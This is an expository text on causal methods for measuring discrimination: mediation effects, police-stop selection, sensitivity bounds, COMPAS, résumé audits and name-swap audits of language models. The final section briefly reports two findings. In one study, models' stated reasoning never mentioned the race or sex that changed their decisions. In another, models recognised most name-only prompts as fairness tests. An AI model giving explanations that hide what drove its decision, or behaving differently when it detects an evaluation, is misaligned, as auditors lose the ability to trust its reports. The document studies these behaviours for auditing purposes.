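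One response to the dispute is to change the definition of a direct effect so that an experiment could measure it. Robins and colleagues replace the attribute A with two components: A_M, which affects the outcome only through the mediator, and A_Y, which affects it only in other ways. In existing data the components always have the same value, but one can imagine setting them separately. The separable direct effect is

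E[Y(A_M = a0, A_Y = a1)] − E[Y(A_M = a0, A_Y = a0)]

Drugs provide the clearest examples of separable components. Pearl motivated the natural direct effect by imagining a manufacturer who removes a drug's side effect, and Robins and Richardson developed the idea of separable components by analysing this kind of thought experiment. A later trial could test a drug without the side effect. Nabi and Shpitser mention a nicotine patch, which delivers one component of smoking without the smoke.

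For hiring, A_M could be the sex in which applicants have lived and worked, and A_Y the sex shown on their applications. The separable direct effect is then the change in hiring when people who have lived as men apply as women. The mediation formula gives this effect too if the employer treats equally experienced people who apply as women the same, whether they got their experience as men or as women.

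This condition fails in the forcefulness example. Two thirds of the people who have experience as men are forceful, compared with half of those who have it as women. The employer would hire 43% of the experienced people who had lived as men and applied as women, compared with 50% of experienced women. The formula would still give −12, but an experiment with such applications would find −16. Separable effects therefore help an audit by making mistakes in the formula's assumptions discoverable, although they do not make those assumptions true.

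The approach requires a credible account of the treatment's components. Nabi and Benkeser consider this reasonable for vaccine trials, where one component may produce immunity and another the side effects, but more contentious elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether race or sex has components that someone could vary separately.

### Drawing the mediator at random

Randomised interventional effects keep the attribute whole but give up the link between each person and their own mediator. Let M*(a0) be a random draw from the distribution of experience that people would have as men. The interventional direct effect is

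E[Y(a1, M*(a0))] − E[Y(a0, M*(a0))]

In the hiring example, a lottery would give everyone a 60% chance of having experience. The employer would then hire 42% of people if all were women and 54% if all were men, a difference of −12 percentage points. The draw is independent of everything else about the person, so the mediation formula applies under the ordinary premises, without cross-world independence. The formula also gives −12 in the forcefulness example, which is now correct because the lottery assigns experience independently of forcefulness, unlike the experience a person would have as a man.

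The drawback is that this effect measures something different. Nabi and Benkeser object that it describes a change in the mediator's distribution, and not necessarily the mechanism by which the attribute acts. They also doubt that anyone would carry out the intervention it describes. An employer or government is unlikely to assign work experience at random, for example. Andrews and Didelez add that the interventional direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect, particularly when the attribute affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

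The indirect effect has a more serious problem. In the hiring example, suppose that 20% of people would have experience only as men, and that each of them, judged as a man, would get the same decision with or without it. Among everyone else, experience changes enough decisions to produce the same records as before. Then nobody gains or loses a job because of the effect of sex on experience. But the lottery gives experience to people for whom it does matter, so lowering the chance of experience from 60% to 40% still reduces hiring from 54% to 46%. The interventional indirect effect is therefore −8 points, although no individual has an indirect effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) makes this its main criticism.

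The interventional direct effect does not have the same problem, because it is zero if changing the applicant's sex would never change a decision at any fixed level of experience. An auditor can therefore use a non-zero value as evidence that the employer reacts to sex, under weaker assumptions than the natural direct effect requires. The size of the value is still the effect of sex when experience is assigned by lottery, not when applicants have the experience from their own careers.

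The names make these effects easy to confuse. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) lists "generated", "stochastic" and "interventional" as labels for the randomised versions, and notes that some researchers call them "natural". Since the same formula can estimate either kind, readers may have to check the definition to learn which kind a reported −12 is.

### Doing without cross-world counterfactuals

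Nabi and Benkeser ask what would make the original natural effect answerable within a single world. Their solution uses a marker, a characteristic present from the start that determines what the mediator would be under the baseline attribute. Suppose 60% of applicants come from families with a business in the trade. Every son of such a family gets experience there, two thirds of the daughters do, and nobody else gets any. A woman's family background then reveals whether she would have had experience as a man. If nothing else confounds experience and hiring, the unobserved hiring rate is an average of two ordinary ones:

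0.6 × (rate for women with family businesses, if given experience) + 0.4 × (rate for women without family businesses or experience)

The first rate, 50%, comes from experienced women. The second could be 30%, the rate for inexperienced women overall, or it could be different. If it were 20%, the direct effect would be 30 + 8 − 54 = −16 points.

If the records include the marker, some of these assumptions can be tested, because a single experienced applicant from a family without a business would refute them. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers exist in most settings, and careers rarely depend so completely on one characteristic. The idea is more useful as a guide for auditors, who should try to measure early characteristics that predict which people would have had the experience typical of the other group.

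Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, recover the mediation formula without introducing counterfactuals. They describe a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which turns inputs into a probability distribution over outputs, and allow queries that recombine these mechanisms. In the hiring example, the query contains two copies of the attribute. The copy set to a0 feeds into the mechanism for experience, and the copy set to a1 feeds into the mechanism for hiring. Combining the two mechanisms gives the same 42% as before.

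They conclude that researchers can express the idea behind natural direct effects without counterfactuals, and doubt that counterfactuals deserve a separate level in Pearl's hierarchy. But their result does not show that cross-world independence is true. A mechanism that contains only probabilities does not specify how the experience a person would have as a man relates to the decision the same person would receive as a woman, so this framework cannot distinguish the populations behind −44 and +26. Like the lottery, the query combines men's experience with the employer's treatment of women at the group level. This is enough for an auditor who wants to know how the employer's different standards affect hiring rates. A rejected woman who asks about her own application still needs an assumption about how the two worlds are connected.

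## Hidden confounding, selected data and bounds on direct effects

The standard fairness graph assumes that no hidden factor affects both experience and hiring. If a factor such as ambition does affect both, comparing men and women with the same experience can make sex appear to have a direct effect on hiring when it has none. Suppose that half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants for a job are ambitious, that nobody records which ones are, and that the employer ignores sex.

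| | Ambitious | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Men who have experience | 90% | 30% |
| Women who have experience | 70% | 10% |
| Hiring rate with experience | 80% | 40% |
| Hiring rate without experience | 60% | 20% |

As in the original example, 60% of men and 40% of women have experience. Experience is harder for women to get, so 88% of experienced women are ambitious, compared with 75% of experienced men. Among applicants without experience, 25% of women and 13% of men are ambitious. The employer therefore hires 75% of women and 70% of men with experience, and 30% of women and 25% of men without it.

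An auditor who adjusts for experience will report a direct effect of +5 percentage points in women's favour and an indirect effect of −9. The true effects are 0 and −4. Both pairs add up to the actual gap of −4 points between women (48%) and men (52%), so the auditor can't detect the error from the total.

The sign of the error depends on the hidden factor. If the factor deterred the employer, as an insistence on high pay might, we could swap the two columns of hiring rates. The same calculation would then give −5 points, and an employer who ignores sex would appear to penalise women. If the hidden factor is ambition, an employer who hired every type of woman 5 points less often than the same type of man would appear neutral.

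### Records of people whom the police stopped

Some datasets contain only one value of the mediator. Police records, for example, usually describe the people officers stopped but not those they saw and left alone, so anyone who uses these records is in effect adjusting for the stop.

Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, and 100 in each group are committing a serious offence. The officers stop all the offenders. They also stop 200 of the other Black people, but none of the other white people. Whatever the person's race, they use force in 40% of stops for serious offences and 10% of other stops.

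| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops | 100 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 40 | 60 |
| Force per stop | 40% | 20% |

The first row is missing from the records. A researcher who compares the figures in the last row will conclude that the police treat Black people more gently, even though 20 Black people experienced force in stops that officers would not have made if those people had been white.

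Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show how to correct the comparison in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. They ask what would have happened if a comparable person of another race had been in the same encounter. Let ρ be the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened if the person had been white.

1. Find ρ. In the example it is 200/300, or two thirds.
2. Work out how much force the stopped Black people would have faced as white people. Two thirds of them would have faced none. The other third would have faced the rate for stopped white people, 40%, which gives 13.3% overall.
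3. Subtract this from the 20% they actually faced. Race raised their risk by 6.7 points, which is 20 uses of force in 300 stops.

The corrected effect equals the naive difference plus ρ times the force rate for stopped white people: −20 + ⅔ × 40 = +6.7.

The method requires four assumptions: (1) the records include every use of force; (2) officers never stop anyone only for being white; (3) force is at least as likely in stops that would have happened regardless of race as in discriminatory stops; and (4) encounters with minority and white civilians are alike, given the recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues do not defend the last assumption, but they point out that every study of this kind makes it.

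ρ can hardly be estimated from police records alone, since they are consistent with any value from zero to just below one. Knox and colleagues therefore looked for outside evidence about New York. One earlier study compared stops with previous arrest rates and implied a ρ of 32% for Black people. Another found that stops produced evidence of the suspected offence for 3.8% of white suspects and 2.5% of Black suspects, which implied that ρ was at least 34%.

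They then reanalysed about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, following a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual method, which in effect sets ρ to zero, classes about 75,000 of these cases (10%) as discriminatory, while the corrected method classes about 307,000 (39%) as discriminatory. The correction is proportional to ρ, so halving the assumed share of discriminatory stops would still give about 190,000 cases.

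An *Erratum* (2020) lowered one estimate of how often officers pushed Hispanic people against a wall because of their ethnicity, from at least 26 to at least 22 times per 1,000 encounters. Without correcting for selection, the estimate was 2.4 per 1,000. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a table of results for Black civilians had used a ρ of 35% instead of 32%, which changed the results only slightly.

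### When the effect among recorded people has the wrong sign

Even a correct estimate for the people in the records may not apply to everyone the police see. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) proves that the effect among people in the records and the effect among everyone the police see can have opposite signs. Suppose, for illustration, that officers see 900 white people and 100 Black people. In 30% of encounters they would stop the person only if Black, in 20% only if white, and in the rest they would not stop the person either way. They use force in 25% of stops of Black people and 20% of stops of white people, so being Black raises the risk of force in an encounter from 4% to 7.5%.

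The records, however, contain 180 white people whom officers would have left alone if they were Black, and only 30 Black people whom officers would have left alone if they were white. Being Black lowers the risk by about 14 points on average across these 210 people. This example is impossible if officers never stop anyone only for being white, so an analyst who assumes that should have evidence for it.

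Zhao and colleagues prefer to estimate how many times greater the risk of force is for Black people in all encounters:

risk ratio = (Black force rate per stop ÷ white force rate per stop) × (odds that a stopped person is Black ÷ odds that a person the police see is Black)

In the earlier example with 2,000 encounters, the formula gives ½ × 3 = 1.5, which matches the ratio of 60 to 40 uses of force per 1,000 people. The formula requires the racial make-up of the people whom officers see, but not ρ or the total number of encounters.

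Nobody records that for New York, so Zhao and colleagues substituted survey data. The ratio rose from 1.29 uncorrected to 13.6 with a population survey of the metropolitan area and 32.3 with a national survey of people's contacts with the police. These figures show that selection can matter greatly, but they are poor measures of discrimination. They do not adjust for where officers patrol or what officers see people doing, and residents are not the same as the people on the street. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of population figures for that reason, and *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using data on people's movements. Zhao and colleagues call their surveys crude approximations, but consider it highly implausible that missing variables explain the whole disparity.

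### Discrimination at a later stage

Selection is less of an obstacle if the question is only about what happens after selection. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, consider a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so the prosecutor's perception of race did not cause it.

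Let A be race as the prosecutor perceives it, M the arrest and Y the charge. The effect of interest is a controlled direct effect among people whom the police arrested:

E[Y(a1, 1) − Y(a0, 1) | M = 1]

To estimate it, Gaebler and colleagues assume subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded features Z, perceived race must be independent of the decisions that the prosecutor would make under either perception. There must also be both Black and white people with each set of features. The effect is then

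Σ over z of [P(Y = 1 | a1, z, M = 1) − P(Y = 1 | a0, z, M = 1)] · P(z | M = 1)

The derivation first groups arrested people who have the same features. Within each group, subset ignorability lets us replace the decisions that everyone would get if they were Black with the decisions that the Black people actually got, and likewise for white people. We then average over the features of all the people arrested. The derivation doesn't require arrests to be fair or the researcher to know why they happened.

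Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated arrests in which both officers and prosecutors discriminated. When the analysis included everything the prosecutor saw, it recovered the true effect no matter how discriminatory the arrests were. When it omitted the police report, it underestimated discrimination by prosecutors, and its 95% intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

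They also studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment, the estimated effect of being Black on the chance of being charged was −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +0.2. In a similar analysis of sex, men were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be charged than comparable women. If a police officer exaggerated the report because of the suspect's race, the analysis does not count that as discrimination by the prosecutor.

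Knox and colleagues are therefore asking whether a person would have experienced force if their race had been different when an officer first saw them, while Gaebler and colleagues are asking whether race affects how a later decision-maker treats people who have reached that stage. In the example with 2,000 encounters, race led to 20 additional uses of force but did not change how officers behaved during a given kind of stop. A researcher who knew which stops were for serious offences would find that officers used force in 40% of them for both races. The researcher could not tell from the records whether race affected the use of force in the other stops, because all of those involved Black people.

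Researchers still partly disagree about when the later question can be answered. Knox and colleagues argue that it cannot be answered for police use of force from police records, because an officer's suspicion influences both the stop and the use of force and is seldom recorded. Gaebler and colleagues accept that force is a difficult case, since the same officer makes both decisions. Subset ignorability is much more plausible when a prosecutor works from a file that the researcher can also read. A hiring auditor could similarly assume it when studying how a panel chooses from a shortlist, provided that the auditor has the information the panel had.

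Selection also affects the datasets that researchers use to build fair predictors. Suppose that half of men and half of women are able, but discouragement keeps half of the less able women from applying for a job. Half of the male applicants and two thirds of the female applicants are then able. Sex and ability are associated in the data, although sex has no effect on ability. A predictor based on ability alone is therefore counterfactually fair but violates demographic parity, like the earlier predictor that used only age. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, argue that this problem is widespread. Common causal models treat the protected attribute as if it were randomly assigned, which is often false in a sample selected from a wider population.

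### How strong would the confounding have to be?

An auditor can rarely prove that no variable is missing, but can calculate how much a missing variable could matter. In the charging study, suppose that strong witness statements raise the chance of a charge by 20 points and are 15 points more common in white people's cases. Omitting them would hide 20 × 0.15 = 3 points of discrimination, so the true effect of being Black would be +2.2 points instead of the estimated −0.8.

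Calculations like this are called sensitivity analysis. The following example applies it to the linear hiring model, with an employer's ratings of applicants as the outcome.

1. Fit the model as if there were no hidden confounding. Suppose that women have 2 years less experience than men on average, and are rated 3 points lower than equally experienced men. The standard deviation of experience within each sex is 4 years, and ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points around the model's predictions.
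2. Let r be the correlation between the background factors for experience and those for ratings. The hidden correlation makes each year of experience appear to be worth (8/4) × r/√(1 − r²) points more than it is.
3. Correct the direct effect. Women have 2 years less experience, so the true effect is −3 − 4r/√(1 − r²).
4. Find the value of r that would change the verdict, and judge whether it is plausible.

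| Hidden correlation r | Direct effect of being a woman |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −1.7 |
| 0 | −3 |
| +0.3 | −4.3 |
| +0.6 | −6 |

A correlation r of −0.6 would be needed to explain away the penalty. The hidden factor would have to strongly increase experience and strongly lower ratings. Ambition would not help the employer's defence, because it produces a positive correlation, which implies a larger penalty. We cannot estimate r from ordinary records, however many we have, but arguing about whether it could be −0.6 is more productive than arguing about whether it is exactly zero.

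*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) applies this approach to predictors by estimating the worst violation of counterfactual fairness possible under a given limit on confounding. It uses a fast procedure for confounding between two variables and gradient-based optimisation for more than two. Even under strong confounding, the fairness of predictors designed to be counterfactually fair deteriorated less than that of ordinary predictors, whether or not the ordinary ones used the protected attribute as an input. This is a reason to prefer them, but their remaining unfairness could still be large.

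Later work has used neural networks to compute bounds on causal fairness measures under hidden confounding and to train predictors that limit worst-case unfairness. General-purpose sensitivity analyses also exist for ordinary regression, and Gaebler and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for studies of discrimination. With all of these methods, the auditor must still decide how much confounding is plausible.

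### Reporting a range

Partial identification means finding the range of values that the data and assumptions allow when they do not fix a single value. The last section applied it to cross-world assumptions. Hidden confounding between experience and hiring also leaves a range of possible values, even for a controlled direct effect, which needs no cross-world assumption.

Return to the original hiring table and ask what would happen if everyone had experience. Of all women, 40% have it and the employer hires half of them, so at least 20% of women would get the job. Nobody knows how the other 60% would fare with experience, so the rate could be as high as 80%. For men, the same reasoning gives a range from 42% to 82%. Assumptions about the people without experience narrow these ranges:

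| Assumptions | Women hired | Men hired | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about hidden confounding | 20 to 80% | 42 to 82% | −62 to +38 points |
| People without experience would do no better with it than those who have it | 20 to 50% | 42 to 70% | −50 to +8 points |
| Also, having experience never costs anyone the job | 38 to 50% | 54 to 70% | −32 to −4 points |

The second assumption allows for ambition, which would make inexperienced applicants weaker on average. Since 30% of the inexperienced people of each sex get the job, the third means that at least 30% of them would get it if they had experience. Together they rule out a penalty of zero, so an auditor could report discrimination against women without claiming to have measured every cause of hiring, although the penalty might be anywhere between 4 and 32 points.

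With more variables, the calculation requires a computer. In 2019, Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu developed methods that sort people into types by how each of their variables would respond to its causes. The methods then search for the shares of each type that fit the data and give the largest or smallest unfairness. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) uses partial identification to study harm along separate causal paths.

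### Ranges for COMPAS

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, apply a related method to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. They simplify every variable to two values, so that a score is high if it is above 5 out of 10. The method has four steps:

1. Use an algorithm to infer which causal graphs are compatible with the data, allowing for hidden common causes.
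2. Discard graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as one in which the charge affects a person's age.
3. Repeatedly sample complete causal models that fit the graph and the data. A hidden variable could take any number of values, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough. With four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, for example, 17 values suffice.
4. Calculate the direct, indirect and spurious effects in each sampled model, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

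In a simulation with 50,000 people, the ranges contained the true values. For COMPAS, the results in percentage points were:

| Change | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from others to Black | 0 (set by the graph) | 0 (set by the graph) | +23.5 to +27.7 |
| Age, from under 30 to over 30 | −23.5 to +0.1 | about −10 to +10 | −26.1 to +31.6 |
| Sex, from female to male | 0 (set by the graph) | −5.8 to +17.4 | −12.8 to +15.2 |

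The range for race is only about 4 points wide and excludes zero, but it is a range for the spurious effect. The direct and indirect effects of race are zero by assumption, because the graph has no causal path from race to the score and hidden common causes account for the association between them. The paper's introductory diagram does include an arrow from race to prior criminal records, with biased judges as a possible reason. Adding that arrow to the final graph would allow an indirect effect through prior convictions. The COMPAS analyses described earlier allowed both direct and indirect paths and estimated effects along them, so the disagreement is largely about which paths the graph should include.

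Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious effect as unfair, because an algorithm might infer where people live and so disadvantage Black people. This concern is reasonable for a score, but an auditor who looked only at the direct effect in this graph would clear the tool before examining any records.

For age, the paper reports that being older has a negative direct effect on the score, though the range for this effect is almost 24 points wide and just includes zero. In the reverse comparison, treating people over 30 as if they were younger raises their chance of a high score by between 3.3 and 45.1 points. But across the whole population, the direct effect of being older is between −0.4 and +9.8 points, a mostly positive range. The sign therefore seems to depend on the group and the baseline, and the evidence does not support a general claim that the tool favours older people.

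These ranges are also not worst-case, because they leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, and how often a model appears in the sample depends partly on the starting assumptions about hidden variables. More data would reduce sampling error but not remove that dependence, because many of the models fit the data equally well. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled values, which an auditor should do before relying on a range that only narrowly excludes zero.

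### What to conclude when the range includes zero

Discrimination may exist even when the range includes zero. With no assumptions about hidden confounding, the range in the hiring example runs from −62 to +38 points, so the records are compatible with severe discrimination against women or against men, or with none. The auditor should report that the direction is unknown. A narrower range around zero, such as −1 to +1, would rule out any large average effect, which could be useful to a regulator.

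Ranges can cover different kinds of uncertainty. The charging study's interval, from −1.8 to +0.2 points, is narrow, but it allows only for sampling error and assumes that no relevant variable is missing. A partial-identification range for the same effect would be wider. Treating the two as measures of the same uncertainty would favour the study with the stronger assumptions.

Better data can narrow a range without stronger assumptions. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record every passing car and matching number plates to police records. Researchers would then know how many drivers of each race passed the police and how many the police stopped, so they could estimate ρ instead of borrowing it from other studies. But the cameras would not reveal how suspicious an officer felt, so the effect of race on what officers do during a stop would remain unidentified.

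## Measuring direct effects by experiment: résumé audits and queries to a model

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications and randomly assign each one a name, to vary the race or sex that employers perceive. The rest of the file stays the same or varies only at random, so the names have no systematic connection with experience, ability or anything else in it. Any difference in replies beyond chance is therefore an effect of the names. Unlike an auditor of past records, the researchers don't have to worry about unmeasured influences on hiring.

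Such a study measures a controlled direct effect, averaged over the résumés that the researchers chose to send, so studies that send different mixes of résumés can correctly report different effects. In the hiring example, the effect of a woman's name would be −20 percentage points if every fictitious applicant had experience, and zero if none did. The measured effect would equal the natural direct effect of −12 points only if 60% of the résumés listed experience, the same share as among men.

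### Two studies of callbacks

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés that carried distinctively white or distinctively Black names. According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 advertisements between July 2001 and May 2002. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%.

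The gap also depended on the résumé's quality. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field experiments, reports that higher-quality résumés received 30% more callbacks than low-quality ones when the name was white, but not significantly more when it was Black. The hiring example has the same kind of interaction, because the employer rewards experience less in women. If Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent only low-quality résumés, they would probably have found a smaller gap.

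Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method on a larger scale to find out which companies discriminate. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, at each of 108 large companies. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Schools and work histories also varied at random, so the comparison is valid on average but not for any single pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the 41,837 applicants with white names and 23.0% of the 41,806 with Black names.

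Companies varied widely around that average gap of about 2 points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method expected to be wrong about no more than roughly one in twenty of them. For sex, the average gap was close to zero, but the gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 points because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. These opposing gaps would not have shown up in an audit of the labour market as a whole, just as neither penalty at the startup described earlier showed up in the average effect.

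These studies measure only whether an employer makes first contact with an applicant. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed discrimination at later stages of hiring, or against applicants whose qualifications differed from those on their invented résumés.

### What else a name signals

A name can suggest an applicant's social class as well as race. If employers assume that Black applicants come from poorer families and penalise them for it, the penalty is still an effect of perceived race. But if the researchers happened to choose Black names that are especially common in poor families, part of the gap results from their choice of names and would shrink with other names. (Some critics object more fundamentally that swapping names misdescribes what race is.)

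Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names. Parents' income and education vary among first names associated with the same race and sex, so Kline and colleagues tested whether employers treated those names differently. They found no significant differences and concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and sex.

The test is reassuring but limited. The study used 38 first names for each race, so each name appeared on only about 1,100 applications. Chance alone would move a name's contact rate by about 1.3 percentage points, which could hide small differences between names. The test also compares Black names only with other Black names, so it could not detect a class signal that they all share.

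### Changing an attribute in a model's input

Auditing a model can be much easier than auditing an employer. Suppose a model computes its output as Ŷ = f(A, M, Z), and the auditor can submit any record and see the result. For a person with mediators m and confounders z, the controlled direct effect is

f(a1, m, z) − f(a0, m, z)

The auditor submits a record to the model twice, changing only the attribute. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the difference between the two outputs is the attribute's exact direct effect. Measuring it this way requires no causal graph and gives the effect for one person, whereas a study of human employers yields only averages.

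Averaging these differences over actual men's records gives the counterfactual direct effect for men. This requires no assumption about parallel worlds, because a man's recorded experience is already his experience as a man. For example, an earlier model scored past hiring decisions and recommended only experienced men. Changing the sex on every man's record would reduce the share of men recommended from 60% to zero, which matches the natural direct effect of −60 percentage points calculated before.

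If the attribute is not an input, both submissions are identical and the effect is zero by construction, so the test adds nothing to a list of the model's inputs. The screening model that recommends every applicant with experience passes the test, although it recommends 60% of men and 40% of women. The tool in Judge Lin's hypothetical, which rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, also passes.

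An auditor could try to account for proxies by changing them along with the attribute, for instance by shortening a gap in a woman's employment when marking her as a man. But querying the model reveals only the equation for Ŷ, not the equations for M, so the auditor again needs a causal model of how sex affects careers to decide how much to shorten the gap.

### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, build such a model into a test for individual complaints. They start from an existing method called situation testing, which compares a rejected woman with women and men whose records resemble hers. Their version has four steps:

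1. Find the k women whose records are most similar to the complainant's.
2. Use a causal model to compute the record she would have had as a man.
3. Find the k men whose records are most similar to that counterfactual record.
4. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's. A positive difference indicates possible discrimination.

Ordinary situation testing skips the second step and looks for men whose records resemble her actual one. In an earlier version of the paper, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) describe this approach as keeping all else equal and the other as "changing what needs to be changed". They place Bertrand and Mullainathan's study in the first group.

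One test of the method used 5,000 simulated loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. The bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. Sex is not an input, but in the simulation, being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average and their balance by $5,700. Most of the reduction in balance is due to the lower salary. The bank rejects 60.9% of women and 39.2% of men. If the women had the salaries and balances they would have had as men, it would reject 38.7% of them.

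The second application used the same law-school survey as Kusner and colleagues, with an invented rule that admits people whose weighted grades and test scores exceed a high cutoff. With k = 15, the methods flagged these numbers of possible cases:

| Method | Loans, women | Law school, non-white applicants | Law school, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 (3.2%) | 33 (0.9%) | 77 (0.8%) |
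| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (16.8%) | 256 (7.3%) | 78 (0.8%) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (22.0%) | 231 (6.6%) | 56 (0.6%) |

The last row counts people whom the model rejects but would have accepted with their counterfactual record. If the second method also includes the complainant and her counterfactual in the groups it compares, it flags more people than counterfactual fairness in all three columns (420, 286 and 99).

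Some of the cases behind the higher counts are doubtful, though Alvarez and Ruggieri present those counts as an advantage. In the loan data, the direct effect of sex is zero, so ordinary situation testing should find no cases. The 55 it finds come from imperfect matching near the cutoff. On average, the women in those comparison groups had a combined score of about $224,800, just below the cutoff, and the men had about $227,900, just above it. Still, 44 of the 55 cases were statistically significant. The counts also depend on k, the number of neighbours. With 250 neighbours instead of 15, counterfactual situation testing flags 534 women, because larger groups include people who resemble the complainant less.

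The results for race have a different problem. Under the fitted equations, at least 6.6% of the non-white applicants would be admitted if they were white, but the rule admits only 2.6% of actual white applicants. The causal model assumes that the background factors are independent of race. If they were, the two rates should be about the same, as they are in the loan simulation. So the assumption probably fails in the law-school data, and the counterfactual records may be too favourable.

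Even with correct equations, the method does not measure a direct effect. Neither model uses the protected attribute, so any effect the method correctly detects operates through salaries, balances, grades or test scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri intend the method for claims of indirect discrimination under EU law, and it suits those better than claims of disparate treatment.

### Swapping names in prompts to language models

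A language model receives an application as text, which may have no separate field for race. Auditors therefore swap names, as in résumé audits, but unlike researchers who study human employers, they can submit the same résumé under both names and see both answers.

Gao and colleagues did this with 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, chose candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, whereas ten of the 12 later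 models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

The paired answers also show effects in opposite directions, which partly cancel in an average. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The name therefore changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, although the net difference was only 510.

A model that passes a simple test can fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models not to discriminate and found little bias when the prompts contained few details. When they added the name, location and culture of a real company, Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points in yes-or-no tests. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when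 they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the effect. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An auditor who read the explanations without swapping names would have missed the effect.

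Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by altering the models' internal activity. They found the direction in which this activity differs between Black and white candidates, or between men and women, and moved the activity for every new input to the midpoint along that direction. In the four open models they altered, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The change also reduced bias when a résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Swapping names would not have tested for that bias, because it leaves the college unchanged.

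More detail in a prompt can reduce bias. In a mortgage experiment, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race in the prompt as "white" or "Black" and asked models to recommend an interest rate. The recommended rates differed by race more often, and by more on average, with a simple prompt than with a fuller application.

A more recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found little effect of names across 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models assessed job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients by rating them, making yes-or-no decisions or ranking four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and those of another group was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the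 rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Being first on a list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race.

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the requests were for. When the candidates in a ranking differed only in their names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and always ranked the candidates equal. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties between names don't show that the models were hiding a preference. To disguise the test, the researchers varied the quality of the applications as well as the names. The models then described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant effect of race.

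These results do not contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models with short prompts that had no company details. An employer who wants to know whether its own system reacts to names has to test that system with the prompt, format and kind of applications it uses.

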